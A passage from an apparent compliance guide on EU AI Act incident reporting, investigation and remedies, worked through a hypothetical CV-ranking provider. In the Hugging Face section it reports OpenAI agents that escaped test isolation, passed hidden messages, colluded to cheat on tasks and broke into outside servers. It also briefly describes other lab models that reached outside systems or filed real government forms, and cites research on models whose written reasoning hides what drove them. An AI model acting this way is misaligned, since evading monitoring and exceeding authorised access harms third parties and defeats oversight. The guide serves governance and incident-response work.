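None of these laws requires a report about the February fall, because the update neither breached security nor involved a medical device. A different incident could trigger several of them. Suppose an attacker entered the ranking system, copied applicants' CVs and changed the scores in a way that excluded women, and the company discovered all this at 10:00 on Monday 6 March. It would face the following limits:

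1. The company must tell the employers about the data breach without undue delay, because it handles the applications on their behalf.
2. By 10:00 on Tuesday, it must send an early warning if NIS2 or the Cyber Resilience Act covers it. A ranking service that runs entirely online probably falls outside the Cyber Resilience Act, while an installed program would normally be covered.
3. By the end of Wednesday, it must report the serious incident under the AI Act if the changed scores amount to a widespread infringement.
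4. By Thursday morning, any NIS2 or Cyber Resilience Act notification is due. The employers' 72 hours under the GDPR also end around then if the company told them on Monday morning.

Under GDPR guidelines, an employer's 72 hours to report a personal data breach start when the company that handles the data informs the employer of the breach. The plan should therefore list each reporting deadline separately and name the person who files each report.

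### The proposed single entry point

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single EU entry point where companies could file several of these reports, covering both cyber and data incidents. It also proposed to extend the GDPR deadline for reporting a data breach to the authority from 72 to 96 hours, and to require that report only when the breach is likely to cause a high risk. This proposal is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which is already law, although the press often calls both the "Digital Omnibus".

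The member states want a different design. They announced their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that each country would have a national entry point, with an information point at EU level. The Council prefers national portals because they accommodate differences between member states' laws, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The Council's position also includes provisions to harmonise notifications and handle cross-border incidents.

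Negotiations can't start until the European Parliament agrees on its position, which it had not done by 22 October 2026. Under the Council's version, a company with customers in three countries might still have to deal with three systems, so it would gain less than it would from a single EU portal. Neither version would replace Article 73 reports, since the proposal concerns cyber and data incidents. For now, an incident response plan should list each recipient separately.

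### Writing the first report

Article 73(5) allows an incomplete initial report, followed by a complete one. DLA Piper says the Commission's draft form is meant to ensure that companies record and submit the minimum information authorities need. The draft form is not binding, and the European Commission's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting* states that the consultation does not prejudge the final decision on the guidance. The company should collect the facts in its own incident log so that staff can copy them into whatever form exists in 2028.

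On Tuesday 7 March, the Irish company could already supply most of what an authority would want to know.

| Topic | Initial report | To follow |
|---|---|---|
| System | Name, version, use in recruitment, first sale in January 2028 | Technical documentation, if the authority requests it |
| Event | Women's shortlisting rate was 17% after the February update, compared with 20% before | Figures for each week since the update |
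| Place | 40 employers in Ireland, Germany and Spain | Number of applicants in each country |
| People affected | About 300 fewer women shortlisted each week | Results of running the applications through the January version |
| Cause | Probably the update; the mechanism is unknown | Findings of the investigation |
| Measures | January version in use since 13:30 on Monday; faulty version preserved | Permanent correction and test results |
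| Legal limit | Treated as a widespread infringement | Any change in this assessment |
| Contact | Incident lead, deputy and reference number | Date of the next update |

The report should separate what the company knows from what it suspects. On Tuesday, the company can support the statement "The update probably caused the fall." It can report the incident without reaching the legal conclusion that the update discriminated unlawfully against women. The authorities in all three countries should get the same facts and reference number, so the company should have the standard parts of the text translated into German and Spanish before any incident.

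The Act sets no time limit for the complete report. The company should propose a date, perhaps two weeks after the initial report, and send a short update if it cannot meet that date. Otherwise each authority will probably set its own date, and staff will have to answer reminders from three authorities during the investigation.

### What the authority does next

The market surveillance authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures. Article 19 of the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation sets out these measures for products that present a serious risk. The authority must have such a product withdrawn or recalled if nothing else will remove the risk, and it may also ban sales.

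A ban is unlikely when the company has already returned to a version that treats men and women alike. Under the same regulation, a company normally gets at least ten working days to comment before an authority orders a measure against it. That is longer than the seven days, so an authority that wants to act within the week must treat the case as urgent or start with milder steps, such as requesting information. An authority's silence does not count as approval under the AI Act, so the company should continue its own investigation.

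When a report concerns fundamental rights, the authority that receives it must inform the national bodies that enforce those rights, which may include equality bodies. The company should therefore be ready for questions from them soon after it reports. National authorities must also notify the European Commission immediately of every serious incident, whether or not they have taken action. Article 78 of the Act requires the authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, so confidentiality is a poor reason to leave facts out of a report.

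### Telling users and the people affected

The Irish company told its customers about the switch on Monday, as Article 20 requires. A useful follow-up message identifies the applications that the faulty version ranked and explains what the employers should do with them.

The AI Act doesn't require anybody to tell the applicants about an incident. Employers must inform them that they use a high-risk system, and Article 86 lets applicants ask for an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them. But applicants who don't know about the fault have no particular reason to ask. The GDPR's duty to contact people after an incident applies only to data breaches that are likely to put them at high risk, so it doesn't cover this fault either.

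The company and the employers therefore have to decide for themselves whether to tell the women affected. On Monday nobody could tell which women had lost a place, and a letter to every rejected woman would mostly reach people whose result did not change. Employers will also worry that a letter invites claims for compensation.

The company can solve much of the first problem by running all the preserved applications through the January version and listing the rejected people whom that version would have shortlisted. The list will contain at least 300 women for each full week, and probably more, because an update can move some women up while it moves others down. It will probably contain men too. The employers should reconsider everyone on the list, since a second chance for women alone could itself be unlawful.

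Fear of claims is a poor reason for not telling applicants about an incident, because the authorities must pass the report on and applicants may learn of the incident that way. In *Meister* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to know whether the employer hired somebody else, but that an employer's refusal to disclose any information can be one of the facts from which a court may presume discrimination. Applicants who would have missed the shortlist anyway may also have a claim, so they too have reason to want to know about the fault.

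A sensible compromise is a short email to everybody the faulty version rejected, with a personal offer to those on the list. It should come from the employers, because most applicants have never heard of the Irish company. The provider can supply the text:

> We used software to help rank applications for this job. A fault in the software from [date] to 6 March may have affected your ranking and appears to have put women at a disadvantage. We have corrected the fault and are reviewing the applications concerned. You can ask us to explain how the software affected our decision. You can also contact [equality body] for advice. Time limits may apply to legal claims.

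The last sentence matters because the email may start the time limit for a legal claim. In Germany, for example, an applicant normally has two months to claim compensation from the employer, and the courts do not start that period before she knows of the signs of discrimination. Employers should have a local lawyer check the text, but they should not let the review delay the offers of reconsideration, because an employer can still invite another candidate to an interview this week, but the job may be gone in a month.

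The company should also plan to report to the authorities before the employers write to applicants, so that officials do not first hear of the case from a journalist. One person should answer the press and use the same figures as the report.

### Penalties for failing to report

The best-known fines in the AI Act do not directly cover a provider's failure to report. Article 99(4) allows fines of up to the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide annual turnover for breaches of listed duties, including providers' duties under Article 16 and deployers' duties under Article 26. In July 2026 the European Union added the Article 25 duties to cooperate with new providers and to make written agreements with suppliers. The reporting duty in Article 73 is not on the list, and Article 16 does not mention it.

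An employer that fails to tell the provider and the authority about a serious incident breaches Article 26 and risks the full fine, whereas a provider that fails to report the same incident breaches Article 73, for which national law sets the penalty. Article 99(1) requires Member States to lay down effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties for any infringement of the Act, so the provider still faces a penalty, but the amount may differ between Ireland, Germany and Spain. For example, a draft law proposed by Spain's government in March 2025 would treat failure to report a serious incident as a very serious infringement, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

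A provider can also be fined under Article 99(4) for breaching its obligations under Article 16. These include the quality management system required by Article 17, which must have a procedure for reporting serious incidents, and the duty under Article 20 to inform authorities about risks. A company that never reported because it had no procedure could therefore face the full fine, while one that had a sound procedure but missed a single deadline would more likely face only the national penalty.

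Providers supervised by the AI Office don't face this uncertainty. Article 75c(4) allows the office to impose the Article 99(4) fines for a breach of any applicable provision, "including those not listed in Article 99(4)". A provider that reports late to the AI Office can therefore face the full fine, while the same delay with a national authority might cost it much less. The office can also impose daily payments to make a company answer an information request issued by formal decision. Some of the procedure is still unsettled. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) responds to detailed rules that the Commission had published only in draft.

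For SMEs, and since July 2026 also for small mid-caps, the maximum fine is the lower of the two amounts. If the Irish company is an SME with annual turnover of €10 million, its maximum fine under Article 99(4) would be €300,000.

Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to an authority's request carry a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, again with the lower amount for smaller firms. This rule covers replies to the authority's follow-up questions, so the legal lead should check them against the incident log before they go out. It does not cover an incomplete initial report, because the provider sends that report on its own initiative and Article 73(5) expressly allows it to be incomplete.

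## Incidents involving general-purpose AI models

The Irish company has nothing to report under Article 73 until it starts selling its high-risk system in January 2028, but providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk already have a reporting duty. Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires them to track and document serious incidents and to report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay" and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it, a threshold aimed at the leading models of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

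Any firm that builds on a general-purpose AI model depends on how well its supplier handles incidents. The best evidence so far is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents that had escaped a test.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents without "undue delay" but sets no limit in days, and the European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 covers only high-risk systems. The reporting details are in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), the voluntary code for general-purpose AI. Under Article 55 (SpringLex, 2024), providers may rely on such a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. A provider that follows neither the code nor a standard still has to report incidents, but must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means and justify its own interpretation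 of "undue delay".

Commitment 9 of the Code covers serious incidents, starting with how to find them. Besides monitoring their own models, signatories review police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They also tell users, and firms that build on their models, how to report an incident to them or to the AI Office. A model provider rarely sees what happens inside its customers' products, so these outside reports may be its only source of information about an incident.

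The first report covers seven points:

1. when the incident began and ended;
2. the harm and who suffered it;
3. the chain of events;
4. the model involved;
5. the material that shows the model's involvement;
6. what the provider has done or plans to do;
7. what it recommends that the authorities do.

The last point has no counterpart in Article 73. A provider whose model had found a flaw in widely used software could, for example, suggest that the AI Office warn other laboratories. Later reports add a root cause analysis, including the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed. They also add any related patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses. The provider notes in the report anything it doesn't yet know.

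| What the model's involvement led to | First report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft or escape of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days |

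These limits also apply when the provider only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model led to the harm. The Code allows delay in exceptional circumstances. The provider updates its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and files a final report within 60 days of that date. "Resolved" means the provider has taken measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the systemic risks. The provider itself decides when an incident is resolved, so an incident could stay open for a year without breaking any limit, as long as the provider keeps filing updates.

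The Code's time limits resemble those in Article 73, but they run from the day the provider learns that its model was involved, which may be long after it hears of the incident. This is fair to a provider that could not have known, but it also gives a later deadline to one that monitors its models badly. The Code also lacks Article 73's two-day limit for a widespread infringement, so discrimination in three countries falls under the 15-day limit.

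Signatories keep their records for at least five years from the date of the incident or the document, whichever is later. A customer that plans to keep its own incident file for ten years should ask for copies before those five years end.

The European Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents on 4 November 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* describes it as a way to demonstrate compliance with Article 55(1)(c), with fields that follow Commitment 9. The Commission said the template would make reporting more consistent and transparent, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025). In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the law firm act legal criticises the template for having no field to show whether a report is the first, an update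 or the final one. Providers can put this in the report's title. The firm also doubts whether the Commission's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing will hold in practice.

### The Hugging Face incident

An incident at OpenAI began in May 2026, two months before anyone outside the company noticed it, when AI agents in training started leaving messages for one another in an internal software store they could all access. OpenAI had intended the agents to work alone and, in many cases, without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw some of the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand their significance.

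There were two more warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a test of hacking skills. OpenAI's technical report records that on-call staff advised there was no need to stop the test. On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic knocked out the software store. Staff took it offline the next day, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the known flaws. They restarted the tests on 7 July. A day later the agents had found new ways to reach the internet and one another.

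The test asked agents to break into pieces of software, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. Some of the tasks may have had no solution, since 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. Agents that got stuck looked for the answers elsewhere, and some inferred that Hugging Face might host them. Between 11 and 13 July, without any human telling them to, they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

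Outside investigators found that about 1,200 agents used the message board to help each other cheat, and 700 joined the attack (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They traced most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and roughly 5% to a commercial model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Date in 2026 | Response |
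|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face, which has detected and stopped the intrusion, discloses it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intruder reached OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert shows agents attacking OpenAI's own network; staff begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | The two companies compare stolen credentials, and OpenAI concludes that its models were probably the intruder |
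| 21 July | OpenAI makes its involvement public |
| 23 July | OpenAI reports the research model's family shut down and locks the weights |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |
| 29 July | Staff find and shut down one more version from the same family |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports |

OpenAI also notified the AI Office. Under the Code, a serious cybersecurity breach discovered on 20 July would have required a first report by 25 July. If OpenAI had filed that report on 25 July, an update would have been due by 22 August, four days before the public report.

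The two public accounts show why updates matter. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated" and wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. Both statements were incomplete. By August, the company had established that agents in that environment had been reaching the internet since May, and that the 19 July alert concerned a different attack, on OpenAI itself. An authority that received only the first account would have had a misleading picture of how well the safeguards worked.

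### What OpenAI changed, and what outsiders could check

OpenAI staff had three chances, in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. Each time, they dealt with the immediate symptom. With a rule for grouping events by suspected cause, they might have connected the three. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it.

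It now also expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, on-call staff let a test continue although they knew its agents were using the software store to pass messages and move around the network. Under the new rule, responders would pause the test by default after an alert of that severity. The Irish company could adopt the rule for any agent that can act outside the company's own systems, because its one-hour limit for the most critical incidents may be too long in those cases.

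OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. It now calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The company improved its monitoring after studying this incident, so this figure probably overstates how well the monitors work. Even so, the gap in coverage shows that a company should monitor its test environments as closely as its products if the systems under test can do the same damage.

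Greenblatt, of the safety organisation Redwood Research, and two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, carried out the outside investigation. They spent six days at OpenAI's premises, according to UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, which reproduces METR's introduction. They took no payment and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. Their agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, mostly from 7 to 13 July. It excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the damage and the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry.

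Commenters on the forum LessWrong found the investigation described in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* too narrow. They objected that OpenAI could redact the report and that the investigators could not question the main model, because OpenAI had locked it away. They also disliked the use of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the attack, to analyse the transcripts. These are serious limits. The investigation provides good evidence of what the agents did that week, but almost no evidence about whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate.

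GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the EU rules do not require an independent outside investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let outsiders investigate or review the worst ones.

### Did OpenAI have to report it?

Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents at all. The Act's text gives each side some support on two points.

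An incident that happens during a test may not have to be reported. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act until a model is on the market or in service. This can be read to mean that a prototype that never leaves the laboratory creates no duty to report, whatever it does. However, the recital reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events* provides for a report when "the development or use of the model" causes a serious incident, and the Code covers the entire life of a model. The recital can help to interpret the law, but neither it nor the voluntary Code can override an article.

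GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement makes the argument for a duty much stronger, because OpenAI sold the model commercially. The Code's definition of a model includes versions with few or no safeguards, so OpenAI could not easily treat the version under test as a separate product. One of its agents copied private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. If the unreleased prototype had acted alone, it would have been much harder to argue that the exclusion for testing did not apply.

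A break-in is not one of the four harms that Article 3(49) lists in its definition of a serious incident. The agents used credentials belonging to Hugging Face users, so the best argument for meeting the definition is probably that they breached data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. A theft of source code containing no personal data might not qualify.

The Code's five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches does not clearly solve this either. The Code's glossary gives priority to the AI Act's definitions, including that of "serious incident". On a strict reading, the limit therefore applies only to breaches that also cause one of the four harms in that definition. The more natural reading is that breaches must be reported even without such harm, since the drafters would have had little reason to list cyberattacks separately unless they wanted reports of them. But a company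 that preferred not to report could reasonably argue for the strict reading.

OpenAI probably did have to report. That duty depends on two facts that could easily be absent next time, the involvement of a commercial model and the use of personal data, so Bastians and Herbosch's warning is justified. It is already doubtful whether some recent events must be reported. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes a Google model that accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model under test that could not load a practice form and instead filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US government website. The US authorities processed none of them. The second case almost certainly falls outside Article 3(49), although any laboratory that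 tests agents on web forms would want to know about it.

Companies sometimes report more than the law demands. In September, the Commission confirmed that it had received a serious-incident report from OpenAI about the German-language wiki that OpenAI's agents had used as a message board. The event fits none of the four harms. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, notes that neither the Commission nor OpenAI has said when the report arrived or which provision it was filed under. He suggests that the Code makes cautious reporting easier because signatories agree that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Code also treats near misses as a reason to reassess a provider's safety framework, so companies that follow it have to track more events than they report.

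Voluntary reports are welcome, but companies and their lawyers decide whether to make them. Fischer and Presta write in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that companies now decide how, when and what to report, and that governments want to change this. According to GovAI, California officials concluded that the Hugging Face incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reports. The incident spread through one company's systems and dozens of another's servers, yet no one was required to report it in California, one of the few places with a reporting law.

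### The Commission's questions

The Commission first used its new enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission demanded information from leading developers on cybersecurity, safety and copyright, without naming the companies.

In October the AI Office confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among those it had questioned. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The AI Office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient. Its requests concerned the Hugging Face attack and an incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

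By November the questions had become more specific. Uuk, citing the news outlet Rapporteur, lists them:

- How many incidents were there?
- Where was the EU affected?
- How have the companies changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices?
- Are new models becoming technically harder to monitor, as some reports suggest?

The first question suggests that the reporting duty is not working as intended, because otherwise the AI Office would already know how many serious incidents had occurred.

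OpenAI and Anthropic have both replied. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was assessing the answers on 6 December and that formal investigations could open as early as this month. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a company for an incorrect or misleading reply to a formal request.

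The Commission could act even if it lost the argument about Article 55(1)(c), because the same article also requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks and to protect their models and infrastructure. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urge the EU to use all its powers, from evaluating the models itself to removing them from the market. Removal would affect customers as well as the provider, so a company that builds on a single model should have a plan for losing it.

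### What customers can expect to hear

The model provider must report to the authorities, but neither Article 55(1)(c) nor Commitment 9 requires it to warn the firms that build on its model. The Code's Transparency chapter helps a little, because signatories commit to giving relevant information to firms that integrate their models, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* summarises. Signatories normally have up to 14 days to answer a request for more, which is far too slow for a company that must itself report within two days.

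Without a notice clause in the contract, customers may learn of an incident from the supplier's website or the news. OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol in its first public statement, a day after linking its models to the attack. The incident did not affect customers' data or how OpenAI's products worked, so most customers had nothing to fix, but each had to work that out for itself. The Irish company should assign one person to follow its suppliers' security notices and open a near-miss record whenever a notice names a model the company uses.

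Many suppliers have no duty under Article 55 because their models are too small to count as a systemic risk. Deployers of these models can rely only on their contracts for notice of incidents.

### When the fault lies upstream

Suppose the CV ranking ran on a supplier's language model, and a change to that model had caused the fall in the shortlisting of women. The Irish company would still be the provider of the high-risk system, with the same duty to contain the harm and the same deadline of 8 March. The supplier's fault may matter later, when the two companies argue about who pays. On 6 March the company should:

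1. Go back to the previous model version or pause the ranking, without waiting for the supplier to accept the diagnosis.
2. Run the same applications through the old and new model versions while leaving its own software unchanged. If only the new version shortlists fewer women, the cause is almost certainly upstream.
3. Write to the supplier's incident contact the same day, using the Code's list of points as a guide, and attach examples with the applicants' names removed.
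4. Ask the supplier to preserve the model version and its logs, and to say whether other customers have reported the same problem.
5. Report to the national authorities on time, naming the model and its version and describing the upstream cause as probable.

The order matters because a supplier may take 14 days to answer. If the company left the ranking running during that time, about 600 more women would lose a place on a shortlist.

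The message in step 3 also starts the supplier's reporting period. A signatory that learns on 6 March that its model was probably involved in large-scale discrimination has until 21 March to file its first report, almost two weeks after its customer's deadline. If the supplier denies the problem or does not reply, the Irish company can contact the AI Office directly. Article 89 of the AI Act also gives firms that build on a general-purpose model the right to lodge a complaint against its provider. The complaint must set out the facts and the provisions at issue, so it would be based mainly on the results of step 2.

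A company should tell its supplier even about an effect that looks too small to report to an authority, because only the supplier can add up small harms across its customers. The Code lets the supplier combine similar incidents in one report, but it can't do this if customers switch back to the old version without telling it why.

The test in step 2 may also show that the supplier did nothing wrong. A model can improve at most tasks and still rank women's CVs lower when it follows one company's instructions. The supplier might never have tested the model for recruitment, and the Irish company chose to use it for this. In that case the company can fix the problem itself by changing its instructions, staying on the old version or choosing another model.

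## Finding the cause, correcting it and returning the system to service

By the evening of Tuesday 7 March 2028, the Irish company has stopped the harm and reported it, but nobody knows why the February update caused women to lose places on shortlists. Going back to the January version is only a temporary measure. The company wants to keep the update's other improvements, and until it finds the cause it can't tell whether its next version will have the same fault.

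### What the AI Act and clause 10.2 ask for

Article 73(6) requires a provider that has reported a serious incident to investigate "without delay". The investigation must include a risk assessment of the incident and corrective action, and the provider must cooperate with the authorities. The Act doesn't specify what the risk assessment should contain. A useful one would cover how many people the fault affected and how badly, whether it could still be harming anyone, and how likely it is to recur.

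A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 management system can use clause 10.2 as its procedure and add what the Act requires.

| Step in clause 10.2 | AI Act | CV-ranking system |
|---|---|---|
| React and deal with the consequences | 20(1): correct, withdraw, disable or recall | January version restored, rejections on hold |
| Find the cause | 73(6); 20(2): work with the deployer that reported the risk | Tests on copies of both versions, interviews with staff |
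| Look for similar cases | 79(4): after an authority's finding, correct all affected systems on the EU market | Check other products with the same components |
| Remove the cause | 73(6): corrective action | Repaired version, new release rules |
| Check that the action worked | No express step in 73(6); 72: monitoring | Restart tests, staged release |
| Keep records | 17(1)(k), 18 | Incident file |

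Clause 10.2 doesn't mention authorities, but under the amended text published by Osborne Clarke, market surveillance authorities get full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data where their work requires it. They can demand source code only if they need it to assess conformity and other tests have proved insufficient. An equality body that cannot settle a discrimination question from the documents can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of the system.

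An authority that finds a breach must order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. That is a short time for retraining and testing a model. The Irish company is in a better position than most because it has a sound older version in use while it works on the repair.

### Reproducing the failure and isolating its cause

Engineers begin by running the preserved applications through a copy of the February version. If it again shortlists 17% of women, they have reproduced the failure and can study it. If it doesn't, something is missing from the record, such as an employer's setting.

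When a system can give different answers to the same input, investigators need to repeat a test many times to reproduce a fault. If the fault appears in 2% of runs, they need about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The engineers then change one factor at a time and hold the rest constant:

- **Data.** Run January's applications through the February version. If the gap appears there too, a change in the applicants did not cause it.
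- **Model.** Swap only the model and keep the same settings and applications.
- **Prompt.** For a language model, restore the old instructions and leave the model alone.
- **Retrieval.** Supply the documents that the system found at the time, because a live search may now return different ones.
- **Tools.** Replay the recorded results of an agent's tool calls, so that only the agent's decisions can vary.
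- **Human use.** Give recruiters the same applications with and without the ranking, and compare their choices.

Suppose the February update made three changes: new training data, new software for reading CVs, and a heavier penalty for career gaps, which women have more often because of parental leave. The engineers run one week's 10,000 applications from women through different combinations of these changes. The men's total stays close to 2,000 each time.

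| Version | Women shortlisted |
|---|---|
| January version | 2,000 |
| January version with new CV reader | 2,000 |
| January version with new training data | 1,980 |
| January version with heavier penalty | 1,850 |
| January version with new training data and heavier penalty | 1,700 |
| February version | 1,700 |
| February version with the old penalty | 1,980 |

Changing one factor at a time explains only 170 of the 300 lost places. The other 130 are lost only when the new data and the heavier penalty are combined, so the engineers should also test pairs of changes. The last row is a cross-check that removes the suspected cause, the heavier penalty, from the faulty version. Restoring the old penalty brings back 280 places. The new data accounts for the remaining 20, and someone still has to decide whether that loss is acceptable.

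### Why the model's own explanation is weak evidence

If the ranking runs on a language model and an engineer asks the model why it rejected a particular woman, the answer may not describe how the model reached that decision, though it will probably sound sensible.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with hints about the answer. When a hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

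In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found the same problem in hiring. They asked language models to assess CVs. When they added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, favouring women and Black candidates. The models could infer a candidate's group from clues such as a college, and their written reasoning showed no sign of the bias.

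Newer models' explanations may reflect their reasoning more faithfully, but an investigator can't assume this of the version being examined. The European Commission accepts that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a particular decision. Experiments avoid much of this difficulty. If engineers take 1,000 CVs, add a two-year career break to a copy of each and find that the copies rank lower, they have direct evidence that the break lowers a CV's ranking. The model's explanation can help engineers decide what to test, but it doesn't belong in the report to the authorities as a finding.

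### The trigger and the organisational cause

The heavier penalty triggered the February fall, but the investigator also needs to find out how a version that disadvantaged women reached 40 employers. The investigator should list every safeguard that could have stopped the update and ask why it didn't. The release test may have measured overall accuracy without comparing men with women, or the product team may have classed the update as routine, so nobody repeated the risk assessment.

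The evidence for this part is mostly in documents and people's memories. Sidhu and colleagues recommend preserving records of changes to design decisions, safeguards, accepted risks, and the routes for approval and escalation. They warn that the memory systems of AI agents may not record enough to support an investigation, so a company that uses agents may have to reconstruct some of what happened from other systems' logs.

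"Human error" is seldom a useful conclusion, because if one engineer could release a harmful update by forgetting a test, another could too. The company should set its release software to block any version that has not been through the test. Staff will speak more freely if the investigator comes from outside the product team and has no role in disciplining anyone.

Some investigations never find the cause, so the incident lead should set a date, perhaps four weeks ahead, for deciding whether to abandon the update and build the next version from the January one.

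### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | When it fits | Side effects | New conformity assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The model learned a harmful pattern | Any other result may change, so all tests must run again | Likely, unless the provider planned such retraining |
| Changed threshold | The ranking is sound but the cut-off is wrong | Employers read more or fewer CVs | Unclear; depends on the effect |
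| Filter | The fault comes from an identifiable input or output | Harmless cases get caught; the model may find the same information elsewhere | Unlikely for a narrow filter |
| Narrower purpose | The system fails only for certain jobs or users | Some customers lose the service | Probably not, though the wording leaves room for doubt |
| Withdrawal | No repair is good enough | Customers need another method | No |

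A remedy can improve one number without fixing the problem. Suppose the company lowered the cut-off for everyone until the February version again shortlisted 20% of women. Men's rate would also rise, perhaps to 23%. Women would still be three points behind, and employers would have 4,300 CVs a week to read instead of 4,000. Separate cut-offs for men and women would close the gap but would probably be unlawful.

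Filtering out career dates has a different weakness, because the model may infer a break from the number of jobs or the year of a degree. In the example, the best repair is to restore the old penalty, keep the new CV reader, and either drop the new training data or find out why 20 women lose a place when it is used.

### When a repair is a substantial modification

A conformity assessment checks whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The provider must carry out a new one after a substantial modification, even if only existing customers will use the modified system. For recruitment systems, the provider does this itself, without an outside body.

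Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change, made after the system goes on the market, that was not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or modify its intended purpose. Changing a single number can qualify if it affects compliance. The February update was probably a substantial modification, unless the company had planned for it. The authorities may ask why the company did not reassess the system before releasing the update.

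Going back to the January version should need no new assessment, because the company assessed that version before its first sale. The repaired version is harder to classify. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) discusses a similar hiring system but does not settle how to classify several ordinary changes: routine retraining on recent applications, a lower cut-off for the shortlist, and a newer version of the underlying general-purpose model.

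The paper draws on the *Blue Guide*, the Commission's non-binding handbook on EU product rules. As a rule of thumb, a change is substantial if it calls for new protective measures because it takes a product outside its original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the risk. Software repairs can count as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. Restoring the old penalty would probably be maintenance, because it returns the system to behaviour that the company has already assessed.

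Ferrario applies a stricter test, based on the philosophy of what makes an object the same over time. In the hospital triage example, the provider also added fairness constraints to reduce differences between age groups. Ferrario argues that this makes it a new system unless the provider had settled the change in advance, because the standard for proper functioning has changed. This test has no legal force, and applying it to every repair would discourage providers from making repairs. The distinction is still useful because a new fairness rule can change results for people the original fault never affected, so it deserves a fresh assessment more than removing a faulty setting does.

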